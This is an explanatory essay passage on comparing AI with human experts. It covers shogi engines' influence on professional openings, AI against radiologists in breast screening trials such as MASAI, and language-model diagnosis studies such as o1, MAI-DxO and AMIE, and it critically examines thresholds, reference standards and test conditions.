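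An engine scores a position by assuming that both players will continue with the best moves it can find, so the score doesn't reflect how hard those moves are to see. Habu treats the scores as probabilities rather than absolute verdicts. In Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020), he said that following an engine's suggestions for more than a dozen moves had ended badly quite a few times.

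People also choose moves for reasons that the number does not measure. Kimura says that a player who is ahead will usually take a long, simple route to victory over a short, complicated one. A player who is behind may try a move the opponent will not have considered, though such moves are generally bad and a correct reply makes the player's position worse. An engine would score both choices lower, although either may be sensible against a tired opponent with a minute left.

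The number a shogi program assigns to a position comes without an explanation. In 2005, Kimura was impressed that a program's log kept the lines it had examined and rejected, whereas players often forget theirs by the time they discuss the game. But each line still ends in a number, and even the best players may be unable to interpret the weights that produce it. Igami notes that Habu has said he does not understand some programs' evaluation functions.

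### What professionals copied

In *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI affected the choice of openings in official games"), Kosaku (古作) counted the openings in professional games from April 2011 to March 2022. Programs had little visible influence until about 2014, because most of them had learned from professionals and played the same openings. The clearest changes came after the May 2017 championship.

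At that championship the improved Ponanza won games with gangi, a centuries-old formation that professionals had largely abandoned. Gangi leaves the king lightly protected but free to escape to either side. Professionals played it 23 times in the year to March 2017 and 120 times in the following year, mostly after the championship. The size and timing of the increase are good evidence that they were copying the program. Players also adopted a defensive formation that Elmo often used, which is now called the Elmo castle and is the subject of several books.

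For some older openings, the effect was more complicated. Yagura is a fortress of slow pieces around the king, and for decades both players would build one before fighting. In side pawn capture, the first player's rook takes a pawn early on, and the second player hopes to gain the initiative in return. A ranging rook player moves the rook from its starting place on the right to the centre or left. Kosaku's counts, for years beginning in April, are as follows:

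| | 2011 | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagura | 212 | 327 | 127 | 408 |
| Side pawn capture | 284 | 377 | 169 | 94 |
| Ranging rook, all forms | 1,233 | 1,100 | 1,221 | 1,093 |
| All official games | 2,379 | 2,666 | 2,728 | 2,721 |

Yagura declined as engines found fast attacks against it, then recovered in a different form. The second player now often attacks before making their own king safe. In a title game in July 2021, Sota Fujii, who has since dominated professional shogi, left his king on its starting square and won. Kimura noticed the same change in how players use knights. A shogi knight cannot retreat, so players used to advance it only after preparation. Some now advance it first and rely on technique to justify the move later.

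Players kept using ranging rook even though several strong engines deduct 100 to 200 points, roughly the value of a pawn, as soon as a player adopts it. Kosaku sees no marked decline, although his own figures show ranging rook's share of games falling from 52% to 40% as the total number of games grew. Nearly all of that fall had happened by 2016, when the share was 41%, before the main period of copying.

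He suggests that ranging rook games last longer and so give a player who starts slightly behind more chances to benefit from a mistake. To separate the effect of the opening from that of the player, he looked at Fujii, who does not play ranging rook himself. Fujii's games against it averaged about 120 moves, compared with about 105 in the four main openings without it. This supports the claim that ranging rook games last longer, but does not establish that the extra length helps the ranging rook player, who also has more chances to go wrong. A better test would compare the results of equally rated players with and without the opening.

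In the collection by Tsuji and Sugimura, the professional Wataru Kamimura gives a more personal reason for ignoring the engines. He still plays side pawn capture as the second player, although he compares it to starting a race behind the line. He makes fewer mistakes in the resulting positions, and a better evaluation after the opening is worth little if he then loses it through mistakes.

### Age and preparation

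Engines changed how professionals study as well as what they play. Before engines, a player needed strong practice partners, most of whom lived around Tokyo and Osaka. Now anyone can consult a stronger opponent at home, and Kimura knew of players near the top who had stopped meeting human partners. *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2022) quotes Watanabe as saying that a new standard line used to take about ten years to establish and now takes a day.

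Yamamura and Hayashi looked for the effect in professional results from 1968 to 2019. Their model predicts whether the first player wins from both players' ages, ratings, league classes and ages on turning professional. Each extra year of age lowered the first player's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. Before 2013 this decline slowed as players got older, but from 2013 to 2019 it did not. The difference between the two periods was greatest among players who had turned professional young, which Yamamura and Hayashi treat as a sign of innate ability. The advantage of turning professional young also shrank from 2013 to 2019. They conclude that AI partly replaces talent and makes it harder for older players to keep up.

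That is plausible, but the study compares periods, not players who used engines with players who did not, so anything else that changed after 2013 could have contributed. The dates also fit poorly, because Kosaku found that engines had little influence on openings until about 2015. The model already adjusts for current ratings, which fall as a player declines, so the 2.2 points are not the full effect of a year's ageing.

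Professionals worry more about what happens when an opponent leaves the moves they have prepared. Kimura had already seen players who memorised an engine's lines without understanding them and played worse as soon as the game left those lines. He compares this to forgetting how to write Chinese characters after years of letting a phone supply them. Eight years later, Habu (羽生, 2026) describes the same problem in *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"). He says players who worked everything out for themselves climbed the mountain step by step, whereas a player who leaves the thinking to AI can feel as if he has been dropped by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there. Even experienced professionals then become prone to mistakes.

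Neither man offers figures, so it is unclear how often this makes a player lose a game, or whether it outweighs what players gain from better preparation. Habu also believes that people who bring their own questions to an engine may learn in six months what once took five years. Kimura advises working out an answer first, then turning on the engine to check it.

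## Comparing AI with specialists who read medical images

Researchers who compare a program with radiologists have no fixed rules like those of Go or shogi. They have to choose the patients, decide how to establish who is ill and what each side may see, and set the score at which the program raises an alarm. Any of these choices can favour the radiologists or the program.

### Setting up the comparison

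Fewer than one in a hundred women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a representative test needs tens of thousands of mammograms. Many researchers instead run reader studies, in which radiologists read a few hundred images chosen to include far more cancers than usual. These studies are quick, but the radiologists know that no patient depends on their answers, and they may not read as they do at work. According to *ESR Essentials*, practice advice from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI clearly outscored radiologists in reader studies of mammograms, but did only about as well as radiologists when researchers compared it with decisions made in the clinic on an unselected series of women.

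AI does not always outperform radiologists on test sets rich in cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a program found 83.6% of cancers and radiologists found 84.3%, but the program cleared 71.5% of the healthy women, while radiologists cleared 84.5%.

The reference standard can change a result even more than the choice of patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google program on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. The program flagged 54.1% of the women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months, and the first person to read the mammograms in the clinic flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that may have been invisible, or not yet there, on the day of the scan. When Kelly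 and colleagues counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the program's sensitivity rose to 91.3%.

That narrower standard favours human readers, because a cancer is normally counted only if a human reader was suspicious enough to send the woman for tests. The wider standard can favour the program, because it is credited for flagging a woman who later had cancer even if it marked the wrong place. The program had marked the exact spot in only 58% of the women it flagged whose cancer appeared before their next screening.

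It is hard to give AI and radiologists the same information, because radiologists normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones and know about any symptoms. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support recalled 1,110 women for further tests, 169 of them because of symptoms the women had reported (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A program given only the image would lack this information. Withholding it from radiologists makes the comparison more equal, but also tests them below their usual strength. A comparison that lets radiologists keep it is more useful to a hospital deciding what to buy.

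### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A program's threshold is the score at which it raises an alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between missed disease and false alarms at every threshold, with the share of healthy people flagged along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. The results of a radiologist who answers only yes or no appear as a single point on the same graph.

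Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist finds 75% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, while a program performs as follows:

| Program's threshold | Cancers found | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 3% |
| High | 68% | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% |
| Low | 95% | 30% |

At the medium threshold, the developer can truthfully advertise that the program finds more cancers than the radiologist. At the very high threshold, the developer can advertise that it raises fewer false alarms. But the radiologist is better, because at the radiologist's 5% rate of false alarms the program finds only 68% of cancers. A badly chosen threshold can also make a good program look worse than the radiologist. Researchers should fix the threshold before the test, using data from other patients, and report sensitivity and specificity together.

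It can be hard to say whether a program or radiologists read scans better, as a study of 3,856 brain scans shows. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, ran a program in the background to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened artery walls. The program found 84.6% of them and the radiologists found 71.8%, according to Russo, in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*. But 92.7% of the radiologists' positive findings were correct, compared with 78.2% of the program's. That works out to about 11 false alarms for the radiologists and 46 for the program. These figures don't show whether the program would still have found more aneurysms at a threshold that produced only 11 false alarms. Independent specialists settled the cases on which the program and the radiologists disagreed, so an aneurysm that both missed would not have lowered either score.

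Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations and got an AUC of 0.89 for AI alone. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Ciurescu and colleagues also warn that the AUC averages over thresholds that no screening programme would use.

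Google's program shows that a high AUC does not guarantee an acceptable recall rate. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran it at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. But at the threshold they had set using those images, it would have recalled 11% to 12% of women, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human readers. They had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

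### Three early claims

In 2016 a Google team reported that a neural network could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, about as well as eye doctors. The reference standard was the majority opinion of a panel of eye doctors looking at the same photographs, so the test could show that the network beat a typical member of the panel, but not the panel as a whole. A later trial tested a different program that made the decision without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the program screened 900 people with diabetes, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and met the targets set in advance for the American regulator. This was good evidence that the program could work unsupervised, but not that it was better than a specialist.

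In 2017 researchers at Stanford University compared a neural network with 21 dermatologists at telling skin cancers from harmless growths. The network did about as well as the dermatologists when both were judged against biopsy results, which are a stronger standard than expert opinion. But the dermatologists had only photographs and could not feel the skin or ask how long the growth had been there. Programs of this kind did considerably worse in later tests on more varied photographs, including more of dark skin.

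The 2020 claim was that an earlier version of Google's mammography program at least matched British and American radiologists. Tests by Kelly and colleagues broadly support this. By their figures, the newer version flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the first human reader did, but it also flagged about 1,000 more healthy women.

Much of that advantage disappeared once people had the final say. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 45,602 women. They replaced the second human reader with the program and asked pairs of readers to settle the cases that each clinic would normally review. Before this review, the first reader and the program together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After the review,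 the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The pairs had overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They often had good reason: in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known, the program had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked only the right place.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in southwest Sweden set up the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) to find out what happens to women when radiologists act on a program's advice, which stored images cannot show. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, the researchers used a commercial program called Transpara to help decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

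Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were told to reveal these marks only after reading the images. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so nobody could choose to work only with AI or only without it.

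*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the earlier report by Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
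| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. They were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. AI support cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, so it would be worth having even if it were no better at finding cancer. The trial therefore mainly tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method could not be much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher.

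The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support met the trial's criterion because the top of that range is below 1.20. But the range includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction clinically relevant. A reduction of that size would be relevant if it were real, but a difference of 11 cancers between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

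The evidence that AI support improved sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 (80.5%) with AI support and 262/355 (73.8%) without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the fall in interval cancers should have been much larger. Many of the 76 would probably have caused symptoms later, and some might never have caused harm, in which case finding and treating them is called overdiagnosis.

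Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and AI support did not increase detection of the least aggressive kind of early cancer confined to the milk ducts. AI support also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, as Sánchez notes. If AI support finds dangerous cancers sooner, the women who had it should have fewer advanced cancers at their next screening.

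MASAI tested radiologists supported by AI, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. If they had recalled everyone with a score of 10, they would have called back 3,800 women instead of 1,110. They were instructed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers said that the results do not support replacing professionals. The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists, so other screening programmes may not see the same gain.

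### What the rates mean for 1,000 women

Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 8 of them have cancer, which is close to the rate in MASAI's AI-supported group. A sensitivity of 80.5% means that screening finds 0.805 × 8 = 6.4 of the cancers. A specificity of 98.5% means that radiologists recall 0.015 × 992 = 14.9 of the healthy women. In whole numbers:

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
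|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Does not have cancer | 15 | 977 | 992 |
| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

Screening correctly clears 98.5% of healthy women, but about seven in ten recalls are still false alarms. The two women whose cancers it misses receive normal results.

Without AI, radiologists would find 5.9 of the 8 cancers at a sensitivity of 73.8%, which also rounds to 6. The difference shows only in larger groups. Among 10,000 women with 80 cancers, radiologists would find about 64 with AI support and about 59 without it. The reduction in work shows even among 1,000 women, with about 1,150 readings instead of 2,070. If specificity fell by one percentage point, about ten more healthy women per 1,000 would be recalled, which is more than the 8 cancers in that group.

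### AI in routine screening

The largest study of everyday use is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a program called Vara. Vara tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared one that Vara had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

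After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls were about equally common. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the adjusted difference depends on how well the statistical model corrected for radiologists' choices about when to use the program. More than half of the adjusted difference also came from early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. The German results make it more believable that MASAI's gain can carry over to ordinary clinics, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

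The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful. When at least one of them used the program, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with that tag. When neither used it, so neither saw the tag, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The numbers of cancers are small and the two groups of women differed, so the difference in rates could be chance.

### Where AI alone has beaten specialists

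In mammography, AI alone most clearly outperforms human readers among women attending for the first time. In the data from Kelly and colleagues, Google's program would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and it found slightly more cancers. A convenient threshold cannot explain this result, because the program did at least as well on both measures. These women have no earlier mammograms, so human readers lose one of their usual advantages. Among women who had attended before, the program found more cancers but also recalled more women.

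AI has also narrowly beaten clinicians at measuring how much blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In 27,382 patients who had heart MRI scans, the program's measurements predicted death over a median of 5.6 years slightly better than the clinicians' did, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds, Slightly Outperforming Doctors*. Using deaths as the standard avoids judging the program by expert opinion. Programs have been more sensitive than specialists to brain aneurysms and to pancreatic cancers too early for radiologists to see, but they raise more false alarms, which makes it harder to claim that they are better overall.

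In a Spanish trial, an AI program cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The mammograms of all 31,301 women also went through standard double reading for comparison. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading, and cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. This supports trusting the program to recognise many normal mammograms, but not to decide whom to recall.

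In colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, AI has been shown only to assist doctors. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which a program flagged possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. With the program, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The program can flag only what the doctor brings into view, so it could not do the examination alone.

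General models that draft whole radiology reports also still only assist radiologists. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reported that the company's models had increased confirmed findings by about 40% on average in a study of more than 237,000 scans. This measure counts what a program found and radiologists missed, but does not subtract what the program missed. The aneurysm program would score 39% on it, despite missing 30 aneurysms that radiologists found. The company also reports that serious errors were no more common in the drafts than in the original reports, but radiologists still review, edit and sign every draft.

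According to Știrile ProTV's *Regatul Unit lansează un studiu amplu de depistare a cancerului mamar* ("The United Kingdom launches a large breast cancer screening study"), a British trial that began in November 2026 will compare one radiologist plus AI with the usual two readers in 700,000 women over three years. The trial will not test AI alone either.

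## Comparing AI with physicians on whole cases

A radiologist reading a mammogram has the whole image from the start and one main question to answer. A physician in an emergency department starts with a complaint such as chest pain, which has dozens of possible causes, and has to decide what to find out next. Asking questions is easy, but tests cost money, take time and sometimes harm the patient.

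Physicians keep a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, and revise it as answers and results arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's chest pain has a 70% chance of being a strained muscle, a 20% chance of being a heart attack and a 10% chance of being a blood clot in the lungs. A cheap blood test is positive in 95% of people with a clot and 40% of people without one. If the test is negative, the chance of a clot falls to

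(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.9%

and the physician can usually stop worrying about it. A positive result raises the chance to 21%, so the patient needs a scan, although a strained muscle is still the likeliest explanation. A physician who acted only on the likeliest diagnosis would miss a clot in about one in five of the patients who tested positive.

Researchers can therefore score whether the right diagnosis is on the list, whether it comes first, how well the physician or program chose the tests, and whether the treatment plan is sensible. A system may do well on one of these and badly on another. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) describes a study in which 21 language models did fairly well at final diagnosis and management but consistently struggled with the differential diagnosis.

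### From written cases to the emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024. Five of the experiments used written cases, and most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies of the same cases:

| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | Physicians |
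|---|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Right diagnosis on the list | 78.3% | Lower, on the 101 cases with a physician score |
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Perfect scores for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| 5 cases about what to do next | Median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 74% |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimated chance of disease before and after a test | Similar to GPT-4, an older model | Much more varied |

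Some of these results are not decisive. On the six unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. On the teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss. The scores for written reasoning measure how well an answer is documented, not how the model reached it.

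The largest gap, 55 points on the management cases, drew a critical letter. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". Caution is reasonable because graders can give points only for what is written. A physician who knows a routine step but does not bother to type it gets no credit, while a language model loses nothing by writing a long answer.

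The sixth experiment used records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), explains the method in detail. The researchers randomly chose patients who had come to the emergency department during a two-week period and then been admitted to the hospital. The final analysis included 76 of them.

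For each patient, the researchers took text from the hospital's records at three stages. The first was triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs to see a physician. The text from this stage included the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's notes. The second stage added the emergency physician's history and examination, laboratory results and written reports of any scans. The third added the notes physicians made when they admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care.

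The o1 model and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text and listed possible diagnoses. Software put every list into the same format and cut it to five diagnoses. Two other physicians, who had read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis, graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When the graders tried to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

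The results show how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By the time patients were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two, which could easily be chance. The later notes also contained the treating physicians' assessments, so both the model and the physicians it was compared with could partly copy those diagnoses. The triage result is therefore the best evidence that the model could work out a diagnosis from limited information.

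Two physicians are too few to show how the model compares with physicians in general, and neither was an emergency specialist. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release's claim that the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency physicians are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient.

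The earlier version claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The version in *Science* dropped "superhuman" from the title and conclusions, although the emergency results had hardly changed. This was right, because the researchers had not chosen the two physicians in the emergency experiment for being the best in their field. The models are now old, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well.

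### How Microsoft simulated a consultation

Most of those experiments gave the model its information without making it ask. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. They turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into simulated consultations.

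Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and cannot get enough oxygen, and scans show cloudy areas in his lungs. The physician or program can ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis. Another language model, called the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals only what the physician or program requests. It does not answer vague requests or interpret results.

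Physicians and programs often asked for tests that the published case did not mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the real physicians had not followed that line of investigation. The researchers therefore had it invent a result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both results from the case and invented ones. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

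Microsoft's program, MAI-DxO, works through these cases by having a language model play five members of a medical panel. One member keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies and invalid test names. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

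The benchmark charges $300 for each visit, which can include several questions, and an American hospital group's list price for each test. A separate language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because any remaining error should make little difference to treatment.

One patient had become intoxicated in hospital while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked whether the patient had drunk hand sanitiser. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

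### How much the physicians' conditions matter

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 American and British physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians used the same text interface as the program and could not consult search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They got 19.9% of cases right, while MAI-DxO got about 80% at a lower cost, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting. Microsoft based its claim that the program was four times as accurate as physicians on this comparison.

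The researchers imposed the ban because the original cases were online, where a physician could have found the answer by searching, and because some search engines now show answers written by AI. But physicians at work can look things up and ask colleagues, so the ban kept them below their usual strength, just as withholding earlier mammograms did with radiologists.

*Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026, with MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's GPT-5. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, physicians could now consult reference works, and the researchers added 325 cases based on emergency department records. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) ("Microsoft's new AI crushed doctors in tests. The results are terrifying") also gives the physicians'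 score without reference works:

| Version and cases | Reference works | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases | No | 19.9% | 80% to 85.5% |
| 2026, journal cases | No | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| 2026, journal cases | Yes | 36.1% | 83.2% |
| 2026, emergency cases | Yes | 46.8% | 80.3% |

If the physicians with and without reference works were equally able, access to those works raised physicians' scores on the journal cases by about 14 points. With that access allowed, the program was 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians, down from 3.7 times. A gap of 47 points remained, so the ban on reference works explains only part of the difference.

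The physicians worked only on the 56 journal cases that the developers had set aside for testing, whereas MAI-DxO's 83.2% covers all 304, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* ("AI has left doctors behind! 83% success in diagnosis test"). This difference probably did not favour the program, since AI systems tended to do better on the 56 in the 2025 study.

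A more serious objection is that all the physicians were generalists working alone. They would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, and hospital teams would discuss the hardest cases. Nori and colleagues reply that no single physician could master the whole range of cases, and that the program is useful because it can. They also ask whether the program should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The published comparison is reasonable for a generalist in a remote clinic with nobody to consult. But it doesn't show that the program beats the specialists who would normally treat these patients, because none of them took part.

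Most of the program's advantage comes from the language model rather than the panel. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases at about $8,400 each, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the panel cut the cost by about $3,000 per case but raised accuracy by only about four points, and it made no clear difference to cost or accuracy on the emergency cases. The panel helped more with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, raising its score on the journal cases from 72% to nearly 87%, Inc. Russia reported. But GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without the panel.

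Cost comparisons also depend on the settings. Microsoft says that MAI-DxO's tests cost about a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests, but the most accurate setting is not the cheapest. The costs are estimates from a price list, not savings that a hospital has made.

### Google's AMIE with patients and actors

Google's AMIE is a program that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatment plans. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a Beth Israel primary care clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but not emergency appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or asked to end it, but never had to.

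Ninety-eight of the patients then saw a clinician. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the patients' records to determine the final diagnoses. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases. It was among the first three in 75% and first in 56%.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

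This result is much less dramatic than MAI-DxO's, but it doesn't show that AMIE and an unaided physician are equally good. Before each appointment, researchers sent the clinician AMIE's conversation with the patient and its list of possible diagnoses. In the surveys that clinicians completed, 73% had read this material, and more than half of those thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE may therefore have improved the clinicians' answers that its own were compared with. The clinicians also had the advantage of seeing the patients later and being able to examine those who came in person. Some were trainees or nurse practitioners, so the comparison was not only with experienced physicians.

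In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis against which AMIE was scored, often because the complaint was minor or went away by itself. In those cases, AMIE could score well by agreeing with a clinician who was wrong. The patients were also a selected group. They had a single complaint and a computer, were registered as English speakers, and were generally younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The study excluded pregnant women and people seeking help with their mental health.

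In August 2026, Nagda, Lee and colleagues tested a newer version of AMIE that could see and hear patients (*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*). One part of the program talks to the patient, another plans the consultation, and a third watches and listens for signs such as a cough or an awkward movement. The researchers compared it with 10 primary care physicians in 100 scripted scenarios, with 15 actors playing the patients. Some scenarios involved no current disease, unlike the journal cases in Microsoft's benchmark.

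AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of the scenarios and the physicians' in 77%. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 98% of the scenarios and among the physicians' in 90%, and the difference was no longer significant. On checklists written for each scenario, AMIE earned 83% of the points and the physicians 68%. The biggest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%.

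That does not mean AMIE sees better than the physicians. They tended to ask about symptoms instead of guiding patients through an examination on camera, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. AMIE guided patients systematically, which earned it points on the checklists. In separate tests of perception, it scored only 3% on involuntary eye movements and 24% on tremors. During one consultation, it failed to notice that the patient was moving the wrong knee.

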